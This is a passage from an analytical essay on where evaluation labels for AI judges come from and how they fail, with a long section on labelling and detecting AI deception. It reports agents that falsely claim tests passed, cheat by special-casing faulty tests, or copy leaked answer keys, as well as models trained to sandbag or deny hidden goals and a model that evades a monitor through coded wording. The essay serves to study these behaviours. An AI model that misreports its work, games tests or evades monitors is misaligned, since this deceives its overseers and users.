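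Labels can leave an error undetected, as the chatbot with 200 false replies shows. Suppose the people who label a sample share the judges' misconception and mark the 80 affected replies as true. Measured against their labels, each judge catches 90% of failures and passes 95% of good replies. Each judge flags 15.2% of the replies, which the correction formula converts to a failure rate of exactly 12%, the same wrong rate the three judges gave without labels.

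## What makes a label independent

An evaluator couldn't identify those 80 wrong labels from the labels alone. "This reply is true" reads the same whether a chemist wrote it after checking a table, a crowd worker copied it from a chatbot, or a panel wrote it because they believed the same myth as the judges. To find out whether a label is independent, an evaluator has to check who or what produced it, what they saw when they decided, and whether the system under test or a related system influenced it.

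### Incorporation bias

One way a label can fail to be independent is incorporation bias. Medical researchers call the test whose accuracy they are studying the index test, and the procedure that supplies the right answer the reference standard. Incorporation bias arises when the index test forms part of the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers will need surgery. The right answer is whether the patient had surgery, but the surgeons looked at the X-ray when they decided whether to operate, so the X-ray influenced the outcome it was meant to predict. The paper finds the same fault in three studies of how well police officers recognise drug use. In all three, the field sobriety test was both the index test and the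 reference standard for impairment.

The bias makes a test look better than it is. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 replies, of which 200 are false, and a judge flags 120 of the false ones (60%) and nothing else. Now suppose the reviewers who write the labels can see the judge's verdicts and accept them unread half the time. Of the 80 false replies that the judge missed, they label 40 as true. The labels then contain only 160 failures, so the judge appears to catch 75% of them and the chatbot appears to fail 16% of the time instead of 20%. If the reviewers always accepted the verdict, the judge would appear to catch every failure.

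People who review medical studies look for such faults with a checklist called QUADAS. The original version, which the University of Bristol publishes, asks outright whether the index test formed part of the reference standard. Whiting, Rutjes and colleagues (2011), in *QUADAS-2*, dropped that question but kept several others that carry over to AI. (QUADAS-3 replaced their version in February 2026, according to the University of Bristol.)

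QUADAS-2 includes a question about whether the reference standard is likely to classify the condition correctly. This matters because accuracy is calculated as if the reference standard were perfect, so every disagreement counts against the index test. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes how this affected the scoring of an AI agent that reviewed contracts. Human reviewers had decided which clauses broke the rules, but a program that converted their decisions into labels marked a clause as compliant whenever a certain string was missing from the file, even where the reviewer's comment described a violation. When the agent correctly flagged some missing tax clauses, the judge marked it wrong. The history of a label therefore includes any software that converts a person's decision into an entry in the answer key.

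Another item on the checklist is whether the people reading the reference standard knew the result of the index test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls the resulting error diagnostic review bias. A reader who knows the test was positive may search the scan harder for disease. A labeller who sees a red flag beside a reply will probably read that reply more closely too.

Labellers should not see the verdict, but they do need the material the reply was based on. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* describes a chatbot that retrieved three passages about house extensions and then told a user that the passages did not give the cost of adding a second floor. A judge given only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When it was also given the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot. A human labeller without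 the passages would have much the same trouble spotting the error.

A test can also look more accurate than it is when patients don't all receive the same reference standard. Whiting and colleagues describe a study of a blood test for clots in the lung, in which doctors scanned the patients who tested positive and only followed up the rest. Follow-up misses some clots, so some of the test's misses were counted as correct negatives. AI evaluators can easily make the same mistake. Suppose experts read the 120 replies that the judge flagged, and any other reply counts as true unless a user complains. If users complain about 20 of the 80 failures the judge missed, it appears to catch 120 of 140 failures, or 86%, when it actually caught 120 of 200, or 60%.

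Finally, reviewers using QUADAS-2 check whether the people who interpreted the index test already knew the right answers. Some of Wahi's agents had access to the expected answers. They found them in files left over from earlier evaluations and copied them, scoring 100% on 47 contract cases. Without access to the files, the same agent setup scored 68.1%. Copying made the agents' answers depend on the labels, even though the labels were still as independent of the agents as before.

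### Where labels come from

| Source | What it can label | How it fails | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Judgements that need training, such as whether code will fail under load | Slips, habits common to a profession, too few cases | Highest per case |
| Crowd workers | What ordinary readers notice or feel | Inattention, popular misconceptions, undisclosed use of chatbots | A few dollars for ten minutes |
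| Program checks and formal proofs | Anything with an exact specification | The specification misses what matters | Effort to write, then almost nothing |
| Real-world outcomes | Forecasts, diagnoses, advice | The system influences the outcome | Waiting, sometimes for years |
| Behaviour trained into a model | Whether a model received a particular training | The training does not take, or changes other things too | At least one training run |
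| Another model | Anything a prompt can describe | It repeats the errors of the system or judge | Lowest for open-ended text |

Experts are worth paying for when fluent work hides a serious fault. In one of Wahi's examples, a backend service kept allocating memory in a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1. But people also make clerical mistakes. One test case in Wahi's contract collection required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation.

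Program checks come closest to providing independent labels because the result of running code does not depend on a model's judgement, though choosing the check still requires judgement. Wahi's program for grading quoted contract passages passed a quotation only if the words it shared with a reference quotation made up at least half of all the words in either. It failed correct answers that left out boilerplate. A proof checker is stricter because it verifies every step of a formal proof, but it cannot verify that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If the system under test translated the problem into formal language, or wrote the tests for its own code, its misunderstanding of the problem can make the label wrong.

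A model can't influence some of the outcomes it forecasts, but outcomes can be very slow to arrive. Whiting and colleagues note that a study of early brain scans for multiple sclerosis needs about ten years of follow-up for researchers to be confident they have found everyone who develops the disease. Many quicker outcomes are decisions, like the surgery in the X-ray example. A programmer's decision to accept an AI's patch depends partly on how persuasively the AI described it, so whether the patch later broke something is a better label.

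Researchers can also create the label themselves by training a behaviour into a model, for example by training it to give wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appears. They then know which models had the training, which is useful for traits such as deceptive intent that nobody can identify from a single reply. However, they still have to check that the training produced the behaviour. A detector that works on these models may also fail on behaviour that arose in some other way.

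### Human labels with a model's help

A label submitted by a person may have been produced by a language model. Veselovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Crowd Workers Widely Use LLMs for Text Production*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to summarise abstracts. From keystrokes and a classifier for synthetic text, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. Summarising is well suited to chatbots, so this estimate should not be applied to all crowd work.

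Newer figures vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and recorded what participants typed and pasted. They flagged 8% of 50 participants as using AI on Prolific, a platform widely used by academics, and 84% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. They had no independent record of who had used a model, so these figures come from an unvalidated instrument. When they asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they flagged nobody, but a fall from four people to none could easily be chance. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) cites earlier work by Veselovsky's group, which found that up to 24% of workers used a model after being asked not to.

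Model-written survey answers can sometimes be identified without statistics. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution* quotes a survey participant who wrote, "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". It also reports signs of a model in up to 45% of submissions to the researchers' own lab. More reassuringly, Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study whose answer was "not yet", though two of the study's authors work for Prolific.

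AI evaluation depends heavily on crowd workers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free text from crowd workers. Of those 100, 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs, and 44 had noticed responses that a model seemed to have written. Six of the 44 kept such responses in their data without special treatment. Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI to fill in the survey.

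All of these studies concern written answers, while a label is often just a click. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two replies is better and then clicks on one leaves no pasted text to find. But a click takes so little effort that raters have less reason to cheat. The rate of cheating on labels could be well above or below the figures for text, and I know of no good way to infer one from the other.

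Researchers sometimes give human labellers a model's ratings to start from. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), a language model rated the strength of evidence in legal cases, and 35 Prolific workers then checked and adjusted its ratings. They changed 229 of the 435. The paper reports correlations of 0.65 and 0.62 between the model's ratings and the workers' as a sign that the two are comparable. But the workers left the other 206 ratings unchanged, so for nearly half the items the comparison is between the model's rating and itself. The workers may have left those ratings alone because they were right or because it was easier, and asking some workers to rate the items without seeing the model's ratings would have shown which.

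### Labels that a model wrote

Wahi's September 2026 study also relied on a model for labels that experts had not supplied. A judge model had to rate directories of code from 1 to 5. Senior engineers scored 15 of the 54 directories and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its scores came within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to label the other 39. Wahi acknowledges that this puts a model in the position the paper argues against, and explains that "the alternative was having no benchmark at all". However, other passages describe all 54 directories as expert-labelled.

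With its best instructions, the judge gave exactly the same score as the label on 80% of the 15 directories that engineers labelled and on 51.9% of all 54. It therefore matched 16 of the 39 labels that the model wrote, or 41%. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting, because the judge had been tuned on those first 15 directories. That is probably part of the explanation, but the labeller also changed between the two groups, so the figures cannot be used to tell whether the judge or the labelling model did badly on the new code.

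The 80% is based on expert labels but overstates how often the judge agrees with engineers on new code, and the 51.9% mostly measures one model's agreement with another. If the engineers had scored the other 39 directories, the judge might have matched them on none or on all, so its agreement with experts over the whole set could be anywhere from 22% to 94%. The labelling model's average error of 0.3 doesn't narrow that range much, because Wahi measured the error on the directories used for tuning.

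The same doubt applies to the study's main improvement. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a net gain of five directories. If those five are among the 39, the judge now agrees more with the labelling model, but perhaps no more with the engineers. Engineers could settle much of this by scoring a random sample of the 39 without seeing the model's scores.

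### When raters disagree

Careful people often disagree about whether a reply is toxic or helpful. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study this problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, without concluding that there is no right answer for an independent label to capture. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a single rater could reasonably give more than one rating. The rater may lack context, such as whether "you're sick" was an insult or a diagnosis, or the instructions may not say whether mild swearing counts as toxic.

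Most rating tasks make people choose one answer even when they think several are reasonable, which loses information. Suppose 35% of raters call a reply toxic and 65% do not. Every rater may have been sure. Alternatively, 20% may have been sure it was toxic, 50% sure it was not, and the remaining 30% may have thought either answer reasonable and split evenly. In the second case, half the raters would accept "toxic" as an answer, so a moderator who removes anything that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic would remove the reply. In the first case, the moderator would keep it. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices cannot distinguish the two cases unless the instructions specify what raters should do when several answers seem right.

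This affects which judge an evaluator picks. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with fuller ratings. The human ratings were partly simulated, though. Guerdan and colleagues had only forced choices from people, so they assumed various rates at which someone who picked one answer would also have accepted the other. The 31% is a worst case and gives little indication of the typical loss.

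The proposed remedies take fairly little work. Evaluators can add a "maybe" option and say exactly when to use it, or ask raters to tick every answer that could reasonably apply. Where forced-choice ratings already exist, collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items worked almost as well as having the fuller ratings for every item.

Two raters who understand "toxic" differently can both be right, and a label that records their disagreement is accurate. But a rater who overlooked the quotation marks around an insult has made a mistake, and will usually withdraw the rating when somebody points them out. Factual questions leave much less room for legitimate disagreement, so if raters split evenly over the heating value of coal coke, at least half are wrong.

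A recorded split among raters can be independent or contaminated, just as a single answer can. If many raters consulted the same chatbot, their ratings will tend to converge, and the evaluator may mistake this for reliability. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 44 researchers had noticed model-written responses, 14 of them partly because different workers' answers were so similar.

### Which changes to the system would have changed the label?

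An evaluator can check most of this history by asking whether the label would change if the system had different training, different beliefs or a different maker, but the case, including the exact wording of the reply, stayed the same. If so, the system influenced the label. The evaluator can ask the same question about the judge.

Coal coke would have the same heating value whatever GPT-5 believed about it, so that label is independent. The choice of questions in the Artificial Analysis test is not independent, because a different GPT-5 would have written and filtered them differently. The legal evidence ratings are not independent either, because a different model would have given the workers different ratings to start from. Wahi's 39 labels would stay the same if only the judge changed, but if the judge and the labelling model share a base model, changing that base could alter both.

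A label can be independent of the model and still be wrong. When researchers train a behaviour into a model, they fix the label before the model's outputs can influence it, and the label stays the same even if the training failed.

The test also does not detect a shared source of error. If a rater and a chatbot both learned the same myth from the web, retraining the chatbot would not change the rater's label. The evaluator must therefore also ask what, other than the fact, could have changed both the label and the reply. A different claim on a popular web page might change the chatbot's answer and the label of a rater who works from memory, but it would not change the label of someone who measures the heating value in a laboratory.

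## Deception and other behaviours that are hard to label

Evaluators who study deception need to label whether a chatbot that gave a wrong figure knew the right one, but they can't measure this the way a laboratory measures a physical property. *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reports "All tests passed" after its log has recorded one failure. The log is enough to label the report false. If the agent's written reasoning just before the report notes the failure, the paper also counts the report as dishonest, assuming that the reasoning reflects what the agent had judged. Without that reasoning, the paper's verdict on honesty is "inconclusive".

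Evaluators can often use a log or a test to label what an agent did, such as whether it gave a false report. It is much less clear where they would get labels for the agent's intent, such as whether it meant to mislead.

### What a deception detector needs

A deception detector is any instrument meant to flag deceptive behaviour, such as a judge model, a set of follow-up questions or a probe. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody can yet test one properly. They define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. To test a detector, an evaluator needs some examples that can be confidently labelled deceptive and others that can be confidently labelled honest. The right label depends on what the system believed and what it was trying to achieve,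 and the same words are compatible with many combinations of the two.

One practical view of belief is that a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so helps to predict what it does. An animal usually wants food, safety or a mate, and if we know which, we can work out what it believes from how it acts. With a language model, we are unsure of both the wants and the beliefs. If a chatbot only talks, we also have no actions to compare with its words.

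Wrong labels can make a benchmark rank a worse detector above a better one. Suppose a benchmark has 100 transcripts labelled deceptive, but in 60 of them the system was only playing a character. A perfect deception detector would flag the other 40 and score 40%, while a detector that recognises fiction would flag the 60 and score 60%.

### Habit or strategy

A stick insect fools birds by its shape alone. A dog that whines to be let out as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may simply have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs to make the opponent believe something false. Smith and colleagues want detectors for deception like the poker player's, because a system that deceives strategically might also work around the ordinary tests and retraining that deal with simpler cases. To learn more about the dog, they suggest watching what it does when its owner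 is plainly sceptical. If it whines anyway, it is probably acting from habit.

Smith and colleagues' AI example is a model that learned to assess loan applications. One copy summarised each application and a second copy made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which got past the monitor and still influenced the decision. It may have planned this, or just acquired a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues expect that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they say that finding out would take an investigation. Until somebody does one, we can't tell whether a detector that reports no deception in this model is right.

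### Role-play

Researchers often get a model to deceive by giving it a role to play. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a secret service agent who guards documents under the White House and has reason to hide a security breach from the President. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in character, narrating its actions ("I snap to attention"), and told the President that everything was secure. MASK's procedure would label this dishonest, but Gemini may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise and given the false answer as an actor speaks a line, without lying to anyone.

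Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. Most of the models judged most groups of these prompts much less plausible than prompts from real users. When asked who had written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often guessed that it was an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their questions may have made the model suspicious, so its answers do not show what it assumed while it was role-playing.

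MASK also labels some replies as honest when they contain falsehoods. In another scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation. The model admitted that the staff knew, but invented a reassuring story about the rodents staying away from the sanctuary. The procedure counted the reply as honest because it checked only whether the model had lied about the staff's knowledge.

Smith and colleagues think such errors matter less for MASK's original purpose, comparing the overall honesty of different models. That holds only if the errors affect all the models about equally. Smith and colleagues also found that larger and newer models were generally harder to convince, so the share of "lies" that are really role-play may well differ from model to model.

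### Prompts that change what the model believes

Researchers commonly find out what a model believes in one conversation and assume it believes the same in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. Since Gemini normally identifies itself correctly, a researcher might label "I am Qwen" a lie.

But Gemini's claim to be Qwen was unusually persistent. After a MASK scenario, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always made Gemini drop the character. When its instructions had said that it was Qwen, it changed its answer only after long interrogation, strong evidence or something close to a jailbreak. Smith and colleagues conclude that the instructions really changed Gemini's belief, which would make "I am Qwen" false but honest.

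They considered whether Gemini was merely obeying its instructions, and rejected this because "Pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an instruction to pretend implies permission to stop, so a model that was merely obeying would also respond differently to it. Their observation that plausible identities persist while obviously fictional ones do not is more persuasive, though they describe it as anecdotal.

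Asking the model afterwards what it had believed does not settle whether it was deceptive either. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two models to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When asked later, the models still reported choices that had never existed, and their answers were spread across the ten options. They could retain a secret choice when the conversation had stated one beforehand, giving it about 99.9% of the probability.

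### Measuring knowing falsehood instead

Smith and colleagues examine five ways around these problems. One is to look for statements that the system believes to be false, without trying to work out what it intended. Evaluators still need a label for belief, and they still have to decide whether a line of fiction counts as a falsehood. This approach also leaves out true statements that mislead.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation FAR.AI, makes more progress by narrowing the target again. It trains detectors on contextual falsehoods, which are replies that contradict something already established in the conversation, such as the result of a command. A reader can label these from the transcript alone, whichever model wrote it. The study assembled 163,016 transcripts, some with such falsehoods and some without.

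Identifying other knowing falsehoods, which they call introspective, requires evidence about the particular model. They accept two kinds: the model gives a different answer when nothing pushes it to say something false, or its training could hardly have succeeded unless it had acquired the belief.

The evidence from models giving different answers has the same weakness as the Qwen example. In one test, a model gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question in all ten neutral runs. The researchers then hinted at a different answer and counted a switch as deceptive. But the hint came from a supposed answer key, which is a good reason to change an answer.

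### Labels from written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model writes that it will mislead the user and then does so, few people would dispute labelling the behaviour deceptive. Smith and colleagues consider such labels sound for 2025 models, whose most sophisticated known deceptions all relied on written reasoning.

Labellers who rely on a model's written reasoning will label deception as honest when the reasoning doesn't reveal it. Suppose a model deceives in 100 transcripts and writes down its plan in 70 of them. A detector that flags all 100 will appear to have raised 30 false alarms, while one that flags only the 70 with written plans will appear perfect. Written reasoning can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

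This problem has probably grown. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite evidence that models can do more without written reasoning than they used to, and several cases in which developers accidentally put pressure on the reasoning during training. Outside evaluators may not see the reasoning at all. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested three Claude models through Anthropic's API, which leaves out reasoning by default, so the record contained none.

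### Models trained to deceive

Researchers can also create the label by training a model to keep a secret and deny it, but training on false answers might only teach the model to produce those answers. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may be repeating the claim automatically, or it may now believe it.

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of supposedly lying models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The developers of one family had written that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming).

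Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own and checked the beliefs indirectly. One kind of model was trained to believe that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it has to choose between masculine and feminine word endings and tends to choose the feminine. On similar questions, the versions trained to believe the user was male or female acted on that belief 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with a newer one. This is decent evidence of a belief, because they weren't trained on those questions.

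The detectors did far worse on these models than on models that had merely been told to lie. For the three that did not read the written reasoning, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65, where guessing scores 0.5. A judge model that did read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an unfair advantage because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases in which the reasoning clearly showed the model's belief.

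They point out that this circularity is hard to avoid, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that the method used for the proof can detect. This problem closely resembles the incorporation bias that affects medical tests.

### From easy cases to hard ones

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can check whether a detector trained on simple cases also works on strategic deception without hard cases that have trustworthy labels. They do not say that such a detector will fail.

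*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that make several measurements look good without achieving the intended result. In its simplest dataset, each item is a short computer program about a vault that starts with a diamond inside. A "robber" and a "protector" alter the vault. Three measurements then record the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". In some programs, a rock of the same hardness replaces the diamond and altered code fakes the other two measurements, so all three wrongly indicate that the diamond is safe.

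A detector could learn from 5,000 trusted programs, which were simple enough that the measurements always matched the truth. It could also use 20,000 harder programs, of which 10% had three false positives, but these were not marked, so it had no labelled examples of tampering. Roger and colleagues knew the right answers but used them mainly for scoring. They withheld them from training because the harder programs stand for situations that human overseers do not understand well enough to label.

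Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. None made much progress on a more realistic dataset, in which a function passes its tests but is wrong. A third dataset had stories about an AI that either earns a profit or fakes one, and there some detectors trained only on the trusted stories tended to rank the fakes above the real successes. Generalisation from easy cases can apparently go backwards. (GPT-4 wrote those stories and also decided what was true in them, so the scoring labels were not independent either.)

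Hollinsworth and colleagues got more encouraging results with probes trained mostly on contextual falsehoods. They tested the probes on eight models that had learned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so the visible text alone could not distinguish them. On five of the eight, a probe scored a random lie higher than a random honest denial between 90.4% and 99.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. However, they kept only the lies that a monitor could spot in the written reasoning. The probes did not read that reasoning, but they were not tested on lies that leave no trace in it.

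The probe reached only 63% on a model trained to do badly at maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may be right and the label wrong, because the model may not believe it has this goal when asked about it. Cooney and colleagues, who built this type of model, had found that it reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This shows that the belief is active while the model does maths, but not necessarily when it answers questions about itself. The probe reached 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour. But the example also gives the model the relevant fact, which makes its denial much more like the contextual falsehoods the probe learned from. Hollinsworth and colleagues were right to keep the 63% in their results, since dropping the cases a detector fails on would make any detector look good.

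Smith and colleagues suggest one way to test a deception detector without labelling individual statements. Two equally good players compete at a game that rewards lying, so each should win half the time. One player then gets the detector. If that player wins more often, the detector is useful, although it may have learned a feature of the game instead of a sign of lying.

### Labels for what the system did

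The remaining suggestion is to study cases that arise in real use, particularly with agents, whose actions can contradict their words. Smith and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this, but they warn that real cases have even more possible explanations and that current models may not deceive strategically in ordinary work. Evaluators can label what an agent did without settling whether it was strategic deception.

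*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' reports with records of what the agents had done. Of 435 reports from real programming sessions, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In one case from the wider study, an agent said its change ensured that certain database tables would exist, but its code discarded every instruction to create them because each began with a comment. Nothing suggests that the agent knew its claim was false.

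These labels have gaps too. In a separate set of 395 disputed claims, Yang and colleagues left 56 unresolved because they could not establish from the records what had happened. That was sensible, and evaluators of intent could use "unresolved" more often.

A false claim to have run a test is among the easiest behaviours to label. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts the runs in which an agent says that the tests pass although its command log shows that it ran none. The log is also evidence of what the agent knew, because an agent's context normally includes its own commands. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents, instructs its judge model to treat an agent's claim as knowingly unsupported if it reports a check that the agent never ran. If the code fails a hidden test, the failure can show that a claim was false, but not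 that the agent knew it was false.

Evaluators can also design tasks so that the result shows how to label the behaviour. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradict the written specification. A program that follows the specification cannot pass, so a model that passes must have cheated. They describe the passing programs as "verified deceptive solutions", but the design verifies only that the model cheated, not that it was deceptive.

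Ghosh's results show why the difference matters. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks, each time by writing a special case for the faulty test. The three Claude models cheated 55 times in total, and they disclosed the special case every time when Ghosh asked for a final report. When not asked, Sonnet and Opus mentioned it in none of 52 cases, but they mostly wrote no visible text at all, so it is hard to call their silence concealment. In an earlier pilot with a small model, a label based on actions alone counted nine false claims of success, although the agent had openly reported editing the test in all nine.

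For many decisions, a label for the act is enough. Yang and colleagues found that sorting out a disputed false claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time. The user faces this extra work and delay whether or not the agent meant to mislead, and the remedy in both cases is to check the agent's work. Cooney and colleagues make a similar case for what they call the weak hope for lie detectors. If the aim is to prevent harmful behaviour, a detector that reacts to misbehaviour in general is useful even if it has no access to beliefs.

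Cooney and colleagues also explain when this is not enough. One dangerous action may be a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas a system that knows it has a harmful goal may try again and behave well while it is being watched. To claim with 95% confidence that a model does not believe it has a harmful goal, a developer needs a detector that works on beliefs, and they consider this well out of reach.

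### Varying the situation

Experiments can provide some evidence of intent. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) recommends varying the incentives and the oversight to see whether deception changes with them. Shkolnikov varied what the deceived person knew. Two models played Alpha, a trading agent that had traded on an inside tip, and a manager asked Alpha whether it had received any non-public information. When the manager did not already know about the tip, the preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher in one model and 13 points higher in the other than when the manager did know. A model that denies things out of habit should do so whether or not the manager knows.

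The size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones. The models' tactics also depended on the prompt. Telling them to present the trade as the result of public analysis raised concealment by 48 and 24 points over giving them only a motive to conceal. Shkolnikov correctly concludes that the experiments do not show that the model has a deceptive aim of its own, but a label for deception does not require one. A poker player who bluffs because a coach said to is still bluffing, and Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows the objective to come from outside.

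Role-play is the more serious alternative explanation. A competent novelist would also have Alpha hide the tip from a manager who didn't know about it and admit it to one who did. Varying what the manager knows can therefore distinguish strategy from habit, but it can't show whether either model is following its own strategy or playing a character well.

Ghosh varied the oversight Sonnet was told to expect, and the results suggest that its cheating was not strategic. Sonnet cheated 22 times on 60 impossible tasks. It cheated 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and 6 times when told that a person would review the work. These warnings should have been especially effective if the model was cheating because it expected to get away with it. But a plain instruction not to write special cases for tests, with no mention of a reviewer, reduced the number to 1. The simplest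 explanation is that the model had not treated special cases as forbidden, although a strategic model might also obey a clear rule.

Even a clean experiment of this kind labels only a tendency, but most detector tests need a label for each transcript. Suppose a model denies the tip in 70 of 100 runs when the manager doesn't know about it and in 37 of 100 when she does. About 33 of the 70 denials then seem to depend on her ignorance, but the results don't show which 33. An evaluator could still check whether a detector's average score is higher when she doesn't know, provided that the detector isn't just reacting to the changed wording of the prompt.

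## Judges that favour related models

When a behaviour is hard to label, evaluators often settle for a judge model's rating, and the judge may come from the same maker as the system it grades. Such a judge may be too lenient. Researchers distinguish three kinds of leniency by how the judge is related to the text it grades.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same bias towards the outputs of other models in the judge's family, as when a large Qwen model grades a small one. Preference leakage can occur even when the judge and the system it grades come from different makers. For example, a developer might train a new model on text written by GPT-4o and then use GPT-4o, or a related model, as the judge. The judge then gives the new model higher scores for some of the traits it learned from GPT-4o.

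All three definitions refer to quality, which makes favouritism hard to measure. If a Qwen judge picks Qwen's answers 62% of the time, Qwen's answers may be better. One judge's comparisons can't separate favouritism from a real difference in quality, as the Bradley-Terry model showed, but comparisons from several judges can partly separate them.

### Keeping the candidate and changing the judge

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice or writing. A judge from each family compared every pair of families on every prompt, with the answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments (194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 judges). No judge graded its own answers, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

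Each comparison has one point to share. A family gets the whole point if it wins in both orders, and half if the winner changes with the order. A judge's average support for the four families therefore always adds up to 2. Awuni and colleagues break down the support that judge j gives to family c as

support(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

where b is the family's general strength with all four judges and γ is whatever this particular judge adds or takes away. Family preference is a positive γ when the judge and the candidate come from the same family.

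Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three gives 4/3 × (b + γ), which mixes the family's strength, b, with the judge's favouritism, γ. (The 4/3 arises because a gain for one family lowers the average of the other three by a third as much.) To separate the two, we can compare the support a family gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other judges. The family's strength is the same in both cases, so b cancels and leaves 4/3 × γ.

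| Family | Support from its own judge | That judge's average support for the other families | Other judges' average support for this family | Obvious measure | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

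The Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally when each is compared with the other three judges. The Qwen judge gives Qwen 0.620 and the other judges give it 0.544, while the Yi judge gives Yi 0.497 and the other judges give it 0.421, a difference of 0.076 in both cases. The more obvious measure compares the score a judge gives its own family with the average it gives the other families. On that measure the Qwen judge looks badly biased, because it gives the other families only 0.460, and the Yi judge looks fair, because it scores Yi about the same as the other families even though Yi's answers were the weakest of the four. The obvious measure was almost entirely a ranking of the families by strength, with which it correlated at 0.95.

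Averaged over the four families, the lift is 6.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Strength cancels out in this average whichever measure is used, so the mistake affects only claims about particular families. By comparison, neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a popular chatbot ranking, typically differ by about one point, although its win rates are not quite the same quantity as the lift.

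The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Awuni and colleagues tested 72 combinations of prompts, tie treatment and judge size. The average lift was positive in all of them but ranged from 0.039 to 0.231. Without the Qwen judge, the average lift fell to 0.037. A rerun with smaller judges at higher numerical precision gave an average of 0.066, but the individual lifts for Qwen and Llama were no longer statistically significant.

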